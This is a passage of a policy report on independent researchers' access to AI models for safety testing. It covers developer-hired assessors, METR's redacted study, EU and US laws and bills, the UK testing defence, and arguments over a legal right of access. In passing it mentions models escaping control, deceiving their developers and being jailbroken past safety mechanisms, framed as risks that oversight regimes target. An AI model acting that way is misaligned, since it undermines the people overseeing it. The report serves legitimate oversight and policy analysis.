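Several researchers thought OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She thought only two of the four assessors could interview employees, who help outsiders discover things they didn't think to ask about. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

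OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Those are real concessions, but they do little for an employee who wants to report a problem privately.

thezvi thinks the risk to such employees is real. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said he spent part of his last week watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised. thezvi welcomes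 the four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to what the two chief executives promised. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. A team of six will not have time to read most of the material it can access, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

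### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's first large study of Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter even when the developer doesn't change the conclusions. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

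METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. These gaps are more serious because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

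Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was studying. He also said that the study was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, whereas the October agreement limits redactions to narrow categories. METR's reports under that agreement will therefore be a better test of the agreement, especially if they cover the same subject.

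Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should see the evidence itself. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against agreed rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A reader who sees only an evaluator's conclusion therefore has to trust a judgement that other specialists might dispute. McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical details that a competitor could copy. It does not justify hiding a finding that merely makes the company look careless, and neither Anthropic's agreement with METR nor OpenAI's with Apollo allows redaction on that ground alone.

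### The team without an invitation

The invented team has no obvious way to join any of these arrangements, and most would not suit its study. They mainly concern sabotage, loss of control, biological weapons and the pace of AI research, whereas the team wants to know what a chatbot tells someone who mentions self-harm. The team also wants to publish transcripts, which it could not do freely as a reviewer like SecureBio or as a participant in OpenAI's biology bounty.

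A public safe harbour is the best hope of protection for a university team that studied a model's answers about self-harm. If the model's developer had adopted OpenAI's 2024 wording, the study would have a good claim to be "academic model safety research". The team might still lose the protection because it published its results without first reporting the flaws. If it had reported them and waited 90 days, it would have a much stronger defence against a lawsuit, but the developer could have closed the team's account on the day the report arrived.

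## Which laws already protect researchers or compel access?

Very few laws give an independent researcher a right to test an AI model. Laws that force a developer to open its systems usually give access to regulators, auditors the developer has hired, or opponents in a lawsuit. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a right for outside researchers, but it covers data held by very large online platforms and search engines, and its drafters did not have chatbots in mind. American states require developers to publish information, and Congress is considering bills that would give access to licensed or selected experts. The two bills with the most detail on access would not reopen the invented team's account.

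### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documents a company must keep about its model, and any further information the Commission needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a large-scale danger from the most capable models.

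The Commission can ask for source code and for access through an API or other technical means. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may appoint experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. They must be qualified and independent of AI developers. Some may come from the Act's scientific panel, a group of up to 60 specialists who advise the AI Office. The panel can alert the AI Office to a suspected systemic risk and ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work.

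A panel member could therefore help to start an investigation, but the Commission decides whether to open one, and an appointed expert does the work the Commission assigns. The hypothetical team has no right to be appointed. It could send its self-harm results to the AI Office, which might not treat them as evidence of a systemic risk. The Commission has been able to fine these companies only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses its powers.

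### A promise not to retaliate

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories generally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators as part of their risk assessment. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. Once a model is on the market, they must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Each company writes and publishes the criteria for choosing among applicants.

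The signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators over their tests or publications. This closely matches the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues called for in 2024. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, well short of the usual 90 days for software flaws.

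The promise appears to protect only evaluators whom the company has admitted, so it does little for someone testing through an ordinary account. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are "adequate", so a company could admit three and claim to have complied. An evaluator whose account the company closed in retaliation couldn't sue under the Code, but she could complain to the AI Office, which might treat the closure as a sign that the company was failing in its duties under the Act.

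Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A team studying self-harm could apply on public health grounds, but a company with limited places could easily justify giving them to teams studying biological weapons instead.

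### Research data from the largest platforms

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission must first designate the service as "very large".

The deeper route gives researchers access to data that the public can't see. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets her and then sends the platform a formal request. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and publish her results free of charge. Her project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce them. The platform may ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.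 The regulator decides whether the objection is valid, which is much better than letting the company decide.

Researchers have been able to use this route only since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. The rules set up a shared portal for applications and suggest kinds of data researchers might request, including results of tests a platform ran before launching a feature.

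The other route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers don't need a regulator's approval or a university position, so those at non-profits can use this route too. They must still meet similar conditions on independence, funding and data security. Platforms must give them access without undue delay.

The Commission enforced this second duty on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including its treatment of researchers. X's terms of service had barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for instance by scraping, and its application process had put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. X has challenged the decision in court.

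In the United States, X has sued researchers and data companies for breaking its terms, whereas in this decision the Commission treated a similar term as a breach of the platform's own legal duty under EU law. Article 40 still gives researchers no simple way to sue for damages, but a regulator can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 40 does not fit chatbots well. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it and had not designated any stand-alone chatbot. The duties begin four months after designation.

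Some generative AI is already part of designated services. Google Search displays AI-written summaries, and xAI's chatbot Grok posts replies on X. A researcher could use the public-data route to collect Grok's public replies in bulk, but would have to go through a regulator to get users' private conversations with a chatbot.

Even designating ChatGPT search would give researchers access to data, not a right to run tests. A vetted team might obtain records showing how often real users mention self-harm and what responses they receive, which invented prompts cannot show. But if OpenAI closed the team's API account, it isn't clear that Article 40 would oblige the company to reopen it.

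### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a report that includes the extent to which they used outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

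SB 53 doesn't give anyone outside the company access to a model. Members of the public can report a serious incident to the state, and employees who work on the risks of such incidents can sue if the company punishes them for raising concerns. Independent researchers aren't employees, so they don't have that protection. They can still compare a model's behaviour with what its developer has promised in its published framework.

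Two other Californian proposals concerned AI certifiers and auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, as the state Assembly passed it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and created a way to report their misconduct. Neither version would have required a developer to give access to an auditor it hadn't chosen. A registration rule might also add to a university team's work if a court decided that its study counted as an audit.

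Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 315 with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes". The federal bill could displace parts of all three.

### Licensed verifiers in Congress

That bill is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. It is not yet law.

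The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and larger companies have more duties:

| Developer's size over the previous three years | Who must check it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | An outside auditor, every year | Whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The auditor and a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months | Also whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

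A company with a weak framework could pass the auditor's check by following it. The verifier has to judge whether the company has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon, a crime the model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

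Verifiers would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants would have to explain their methods, name their planned subcontractors and show their independence from the AI industry. Developers would still choose their own verifiers from those with a licence, which gives verifiers some reason to please their clients. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence if the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

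The auditor and the verifier would both be entitled to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. A developer could forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, and could require it to read them on the developer's premises. Restrictions on a verifier would have to be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limit in its report. The bill would let a verifier demand to speak to any employee it reasonably needed to, whereas under the voluntary agreements of autumn 2026, OpenAI chooses which employees some assessors may interview.

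A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so one refusal lasting 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who had joined the scheme could also ask a court to order compliance. A verifier could report the refusal to them but couldn't sue over it.

The developer would publish the report but could first remove trade secrets and several other kinds of sensitive information, so readers would see much less than the verifier does. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they considered too broad. An outside expert who suspected that the redacted material undermined the conclusion would have no right to request a review. The bill also exempts the verification reports and supporting material held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests.

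### Where other researchers fit

A university could enter this scheme as a subcontractor, because verifiers may pass part of an assessment to an organisation with specialist knowledge, for example of biological weapons. The subcontractor would take on the verifier's duties for that part, including those on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. This could suit a laboratory with a rare skill, but the laboratory would become a contracted evaluator.

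The FRONTIER Act gives nothing similar to independent researchers. It doesn't guarantee that they may test a public model, and it doesn't bar developers from closing their accounts. It does shield licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over harm caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed. That shield doesn't cover independent researchers, whose main worry is a legal claim from the developer itself.

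The bill would let a researcher, like any member of the public, send the Under Secretary a confidential report of a critical safety incident. It limits these incidents to stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A chatbot that encourages self-harm would not normally qualify. The Under Secretary would have to read incident reports from developers but could ignore those from the public.

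Developers have supported parts of this approach. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company backed the bill's outside audits but hadn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that, under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

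### Could a state go further?

The federal bill could make it harder for states to create a right of access. Section 9 of the July text would forbid states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The audit category expressly includes a requirement to provide access to a model, its weights or its training data for an outside assessment.

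If Illinois passed a law requiring developers to give access to any qualified university team, Section 9 would probably block it for research into whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It shouldn't block the law for research into bias in hiring, which isn't a catastrophic risk under the bill's definition. Section 9 also leaves states free to protect minors, and mentions content that promotes self-harm. A state could therefore probably require developers to give access to a team studying what chatbots tell teenagers about self-harm, though a developer might raise constitutional objections.

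The July bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released by Obernolte and Trahan. The draft's preemption of state law would have lasted three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July text has no time limit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, thinks even three years is too long, and told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

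The clause may not survive in its July form. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The full text had not been published ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

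A floor would help states that want to give more researchers access only if their laws counted as "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide that. A state could argue that more testing finds more faults. A developer could answer that each extra person with access to a dangerous model adds a security risk, so a right of access makes the public less safe. If the revised text didn't settle this, courts would have to.

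Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then have to start again. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of a bill that will compete with the revised one, on the same day that Trahan released her summary.

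### A test-bed at the National Security Agency

Senator Mark Warner's proposed U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would explicitly give outside researchers a small role. Its main rule would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before its release. The NSA's AI Security Center would have access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it.

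The NSA would then run a secure test-bed, a controlled set of computers for trying out models before their public release. Companies and federal agencies could use it, and so could "qualified independent expert participants", at a subsidised price. The NSA would write the terms, but it could limit what researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified information or proprietary information from private participants.

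This could be valuable to a security researcher, but the NSA would decide whether she was qualified, and a company could describe a great deal as proprietary. The test-bed is for security research, so a team studying bias or self-harm might not get in.

A company that withheld its model from the NSA would have seven days to withdraw the model from the market and hand over access, after which it could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The drafting is odd because the fine applies for each day the model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", which only the NSA can provide. Researchers couldn't bring a claim themselves.

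The bill would also create a public database of AI safety and security incidents that academics and civil society groups could contribute to. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would decide which reports to include and would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

The bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability could be more useful to auditors than the database. It includes weaknesses open to attacks "designed to circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of a system, which describes many jailbreaks. The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute good-faith researchers and the copyright exemption for security research both depend on whether the researcher is looking for a security flaw or vulnerability. Warner's definition would apply only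 within his bill, but a researcher could cite it as evidence of how Congress understood the term. The bill's testing and reporting provisions don't protect researchers from lawsuits or account closures.

### A British defence for one kind of test

British law specifically addresses a legal risk to testers that a developer's permission can't remove. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in Britain whatever the purpose, apart from narrow exceptions for work such as criminal investigations. Someone who asked an image generator for such an image to check that it refused could commit the offence if it didn't. Developers and child protection charities therefore couldn't safely run the most direct test.

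In November 2025 the UK government added a testing defence to what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers can authorise particular organisations to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, under conditions set in regulations. The government said it had in mind AI developers and bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material online. The scheme also covers testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

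An authorised tester who keeps to the conditions has a defence to the crime. The scheme permits testing but creates no right of access, so a tester can't use it to compel a company to provide its model. Someone without authorisation can still be prosecuted, even if the developer invited the test.

The British scheme's narrowness is easy to justify, because people who wanted the images could also claim a general research defence. But that narrowness makes it a poor model for studies of bias or bad medical advice, where the outputs are usually lawful to possess and a list of approved testers would exclude people for little benefit. The scheme is more useful as a precedent for government-approved tests of other illegal or dangerous outputs.

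### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A US court has ordered OpenAI to hand over far more outputs than any researcher has collected. *The New York Times* and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for real users. They sought the outputs through discovery, the pretrial process in which parties to a US lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from each other.

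The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and the publishers accepted that number. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that seemed to involve the publishers' work. In November 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

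OpenAI argued that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would invade its users' privacy. The judges accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought three things protected it well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of stored conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting who could see the material and how they could use it. Conversations without copied articles could also be relevant, since OpenAI relies on fair use and might point to ChatGPT's other uses.

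Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because a user may describe her job, her town and an unusual illness in the same message. The protective order is therefore important for users' privacy, but it also keeps safety researchers out. The publishers' lawyers and approved experts can study the conversations for the lawsuit, but they can't share them with a university that wants to study self-harm.

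The invented team would need a legal claim against the developer to start this process, and curiosity about a model's safety isn't enough. Even with a claim, it could obtain only evidence that was relevant and proportionate to the dispute. If a party defies a discovery order, a judge can impose strong sanctions, such as treating disputed facts as proved or holding the party in contempt, but this remedy is available only to litigants.

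Researchers can benefit indirectly from evidence that the parties file in open court, which may become public. An expert's report could contain the first reliable figures on how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles for ordinary users. People outside the case can also ask the judge to unseal particular filings. The 20 million conversations are likely to stay sealed.

### The answers compared

| Measure and status | Who gets in | To what | On what conditions | If the developer refuses |
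|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 (law) | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | The Commission needs to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Independent evaluators chosen under the company's published criteria | The most capable version, reasoning traces, the version with the fewest safeguards | Good-faith rules and a disclosure procedure | The AI Office may take it into account; evaluators can't sue under the Code |
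| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 (law) | Vetted researchers; for public data, also non-profits | Data from designated platforms and search engines | Independence, disclosed funding, data security, research on systemic risks | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 (law) | Nobody from outside | Published frameworks and reports only | None for readers | Up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish |
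| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Hired auditors and licensed verifiers | Records, staff and systems | Independence, confidentiality and security rules | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | The NSA; experts it accepts at its test-bed | Unreleased frontier models | The NSA's terms, including some limits on publication | At least $100,000 a day for withholding a model from the NSA |
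| UK testing defence (law) | Testers authorised by ministers | No access granted; a defence for creating otherwise illegal images | Conditions set in regulations | Nothing |
| US discovery (law) | Parties to a lawsuit, their lawyers and approved experts | Relevant evidence, including stored conversations | Proportionality and a protective order | Court sanctions, including contempt |

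## What are the arguments for and against a legal right of access?

Very few existing laws oblige a developer to give independent researchers access, so anyone who wants a wider right has to argue for a new one. Even if nobody owns the copyright in a chatbot's answers, it does not follow that the developer must share them with the public. A better argument for a right of access depends on how much access developers will allow voluntarily and on what harm a legal duty might do.

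### From unowned answers to a duty to supply them

The absence of copyright in a work doesn't give anyone a right of access to it. If a private library holds the only surviving copy of a novel printed in 1750, anyone with photographs of the pages may reprint them because the copyright has expired, but the library can still refuse to let anyone in. Similarly, in *Feist*, the phone book case, Rural couldn't stop Feist from using listings that Rural had already printed, but the ruling didn't oblige Rural to supply any.

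A safety researcher is in a weaker position than the novel's readers because the answers she wants don't exist yet. If she demands 20,000 answers, she is demanding a service that uses the developer's computers and electricity. The lack of copyright lets her use the answers she already has, but it doesn't oblige anyone to produce more.

Basing a right of access on the developer's lack of ownership would also give the right to the wrong people. A company building a rival chatbot could demand outputs on the same terms as a team studying self-harm. A British researcher might lose the right if a court found that the developer owned the outputs under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, even though the public would need the audit just as much.

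Four further premises would repair the argument:

1. The public has a strong interest in knowing how widely used models behave.
2. Outsiders can learn important parts of this from outputs, which only the developer can supply.
3. Developers won't voluntarily give enough access to people they haven't chosen.
4. A legal duty would do more good than harm, and no milder rule would achieve as much.

Given these premises, copyright hardly matters, because governments inspect restaurants, banks and nuclear plants even though what they inspect clearly belongs to someone else. The US rule that copyright requires a human author removes only one objection, that researchers would be taking text that belongs to the developer.

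Few people in this debate dispute the first premise, since OpenAI and Anthropic both call for outside evaluation. People disagree about the other premises and about who the outside evaluators should be.

A more modest duty would make the fourth premise easier to defend. The developer couldn't refuse a paying customer merely because she studied its product, but it could still set its prices and withdraw old models. The researcher would get only what the developer sells to everyone else. Innkeepers and common carriers have long had a comparable duty to serve the general public.

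### Independence from the company under test

Adan and colleagues judge an evaluator's independence partly by whether it can choose its targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, keep working across model releases, and attack a system without risking its access. A researcher with an ordinary account can choose her targets and publish, but she may lose the account at any time. An evaluator invited by the developer may fall short on all four.

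The developer can have this effect without censoring anything. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, the non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, give unusually direct evidence in the same article. They said they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the pressure.

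METR's record shows that such work often depends on an invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments published between March 2023 and September 2026, and a developer was a partner in 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights. METR could run these models itself, so it needed no permission to test them, though it may have had several reasons for working with American companies.

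Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* compares evaluators who depend on developers to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The comparison fits a commercial auditor better than METR, which takes no payment from developers.

### More testers and more questions

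Stanford HAI argues that thousands of specialists could help to test AI models, and that protecting them would increase the scale, diversity and independence of evaluations. A few chosen organisations can't match that range. The agreements of autumn 2026 mostly concern sabotage, loss of control and weapons, whereas a children's nurse or a fraud investigator would ask about other risks.

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) similarly criticizes government testing because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) relies on voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates largely on national security. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding, that would also study subjects such as privacy and the reliability of information.

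Language and geography limit coverage too. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Some teams designed their own tests but relied on others for computers, money or model access, and these teams were at most partly independent. A right to buy access would solve only part of this problem. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Providers also charge in dollars, which makes costs unpredictable for a laboratory with a budget in shillings.

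Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds that many researchers who find flaws never report them, or tell only one of the companies affected. It attributes this to a lack of legal protection and reporting channels. This is good evidence for protecting researchers from lawsuits, but weaker evidence for requiring developers to give them access.

### The record on social media

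The third premise, that developers won't volunteer enough access, is a prediction, and the history of social media gives it some support. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported that the 2024 open letter calling for a safe harbour warned AI companies against repeating social media platforms' mistakes.

In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, as its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required, but an FTC official replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, which many academic studies had used, and it later offered institutions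 packages that reportedly started at $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Academics and non-profits could apply to use its replacement, but most news organisations could not.

These cases show that voluntary access can disappear when a company changes its priorities. Chatbot researchers are more exposed to this than social media researchers, who could still read public posts without an API. The cases don't show that the companies were punishing critics. Twitter's new prices, for example, applied to everyone.

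Developers can draw a different lesson from Facebook, that a university post does not guarantee good faith. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, collected users' data through a personality quiz and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Most of the people whose data he took had never opened the quiz, and Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. A chatbot auditor usually writes her own prompts, so she can do much less damage of that kind.

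### Dangerous answers

Some outputs could help people do serious harm. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion column in the Financial Express, strongly favours independent evaluators but accepts that publishing a model's exact weaknesses, or the steps for exploiting them, could do real damage. It proposes limiting what evaluators disclose.

Limits on disclosure wouldn't stop someone who wanted dangerous information, such as how to grow a pathogen, for her own use. Giving researchers ordinary accounts would add little danger, because other customers can already get the same outputs. The danger would grow if the law also forbade developers to close a researcher's account when she kept asking for such information, because people who wanted to misuse it would then claim to be researchers.

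A statute could exclude a short list of subjects, such as biological weapons, from any general right of access and leave them to approved laboratories. Studies of bias or bad medical advice wouldn't need the same restriction. Subjects in between, such as computer security, are harder because the prompts that reveal a dangerous ability may be the ones an attacker would send.

### Copying a model under cover of research

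Developers also worry that a rival could use research access for distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says the leading companies don't release the weights of even their older models, partly because of this fear. Goyal and colleagues note that people can also use an API to work out some of a model's internal characteristics.

A limit on the number of prompts would answer much of this objection. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 involved more than 16 million exchanges. If each research team could send 20,000 prompts, as the invented team did, collecting 16 million answers would take 800 teams. The law could also forbid researchers to train competing models on the answers.

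Volume limits work only if one person can't pose as hundreds, and the accused companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts. A right of access would therefore need identity checks. Even with both safeguards, a few thousand well-chosen answers might be enough to copy a narrow skill.

### Privacy, cost and poor studies

A developer has good reason not to share logs of users' chatbot conversations with strangers, because they can be very private. The invented team's tests didn't raise this problem, because the team wrote every prompt itself and never saw another customer's conversation. The tests could still reveal personal details that a model had memorised from its training data, so researchers would need rules for storing and publishing such details.

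Auditors, like developers, have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a problem of mutual privacy, in which one side needs information that the other has reason to protect. For instance, if an auditor sends her test questions to the developer's computers, the developer could train the next model on them. A right of access should therefore limit what the developer may do with her questions.

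The burden on the developer is a serious objection to audits inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) accepts that such audits may slow or displace other work, and suggests standard contracts and a dedicated member of staff to reduce the burden. A researcher who only needs outputs can pay the ordinary price, so the developer's main expense is identity checks and appeals. The researcher's own bill may be a bigger problem. Hatheway suggests paying for independent testing with government and philanthropic money, including some from existing technology subsidies.

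Hatheway also answers the complaint that outside scrutiny stifles innovation. She argues that independent testing would build the trust that companies need, citing a global survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. But the survey doesn't show that audits would reassure people, and an audit that found serious faults might reasonably make them warier.

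A developer may also fear that more access will produce more bad studies. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models only as chatbots. Such a test can badly misjudge a model that now carries out long tasks using other software. Journalists may report a careless study as widely as a sound one.

The best reply is to make studies easier to check. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends disclosing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. A right of access could require researchers to disclose their methods and keep their transcripts. The right would also let a second team repeat the test, which no outsider could do with the investigation at OpenAI's offices. Choosing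 the evaluators in advance doesn't prevent errors, since the investigators at OpenAI had to rely on AI agents that often got things wrong.

### Would licensed auditors be enough?

Developers prefer an alternative in which a small number of approved auditors get much deeper access. CBS News reports that OpenAI supports the mandatory outside audits in the FRONTIER Act, and Baker Botts writes that Anthropic's draft bill provides for registered evaluators. Neither proposal gives other researchers a right to test the models.

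*Frontier AI Auditing* makes a strong case for specialists. It calls assessments of public information and products "valuable but insufficient", because they can't show how a company makes safety decisions or uses unreleased models. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. The paper proposes an accreditation scheme and a separate body to supervise the auditors.

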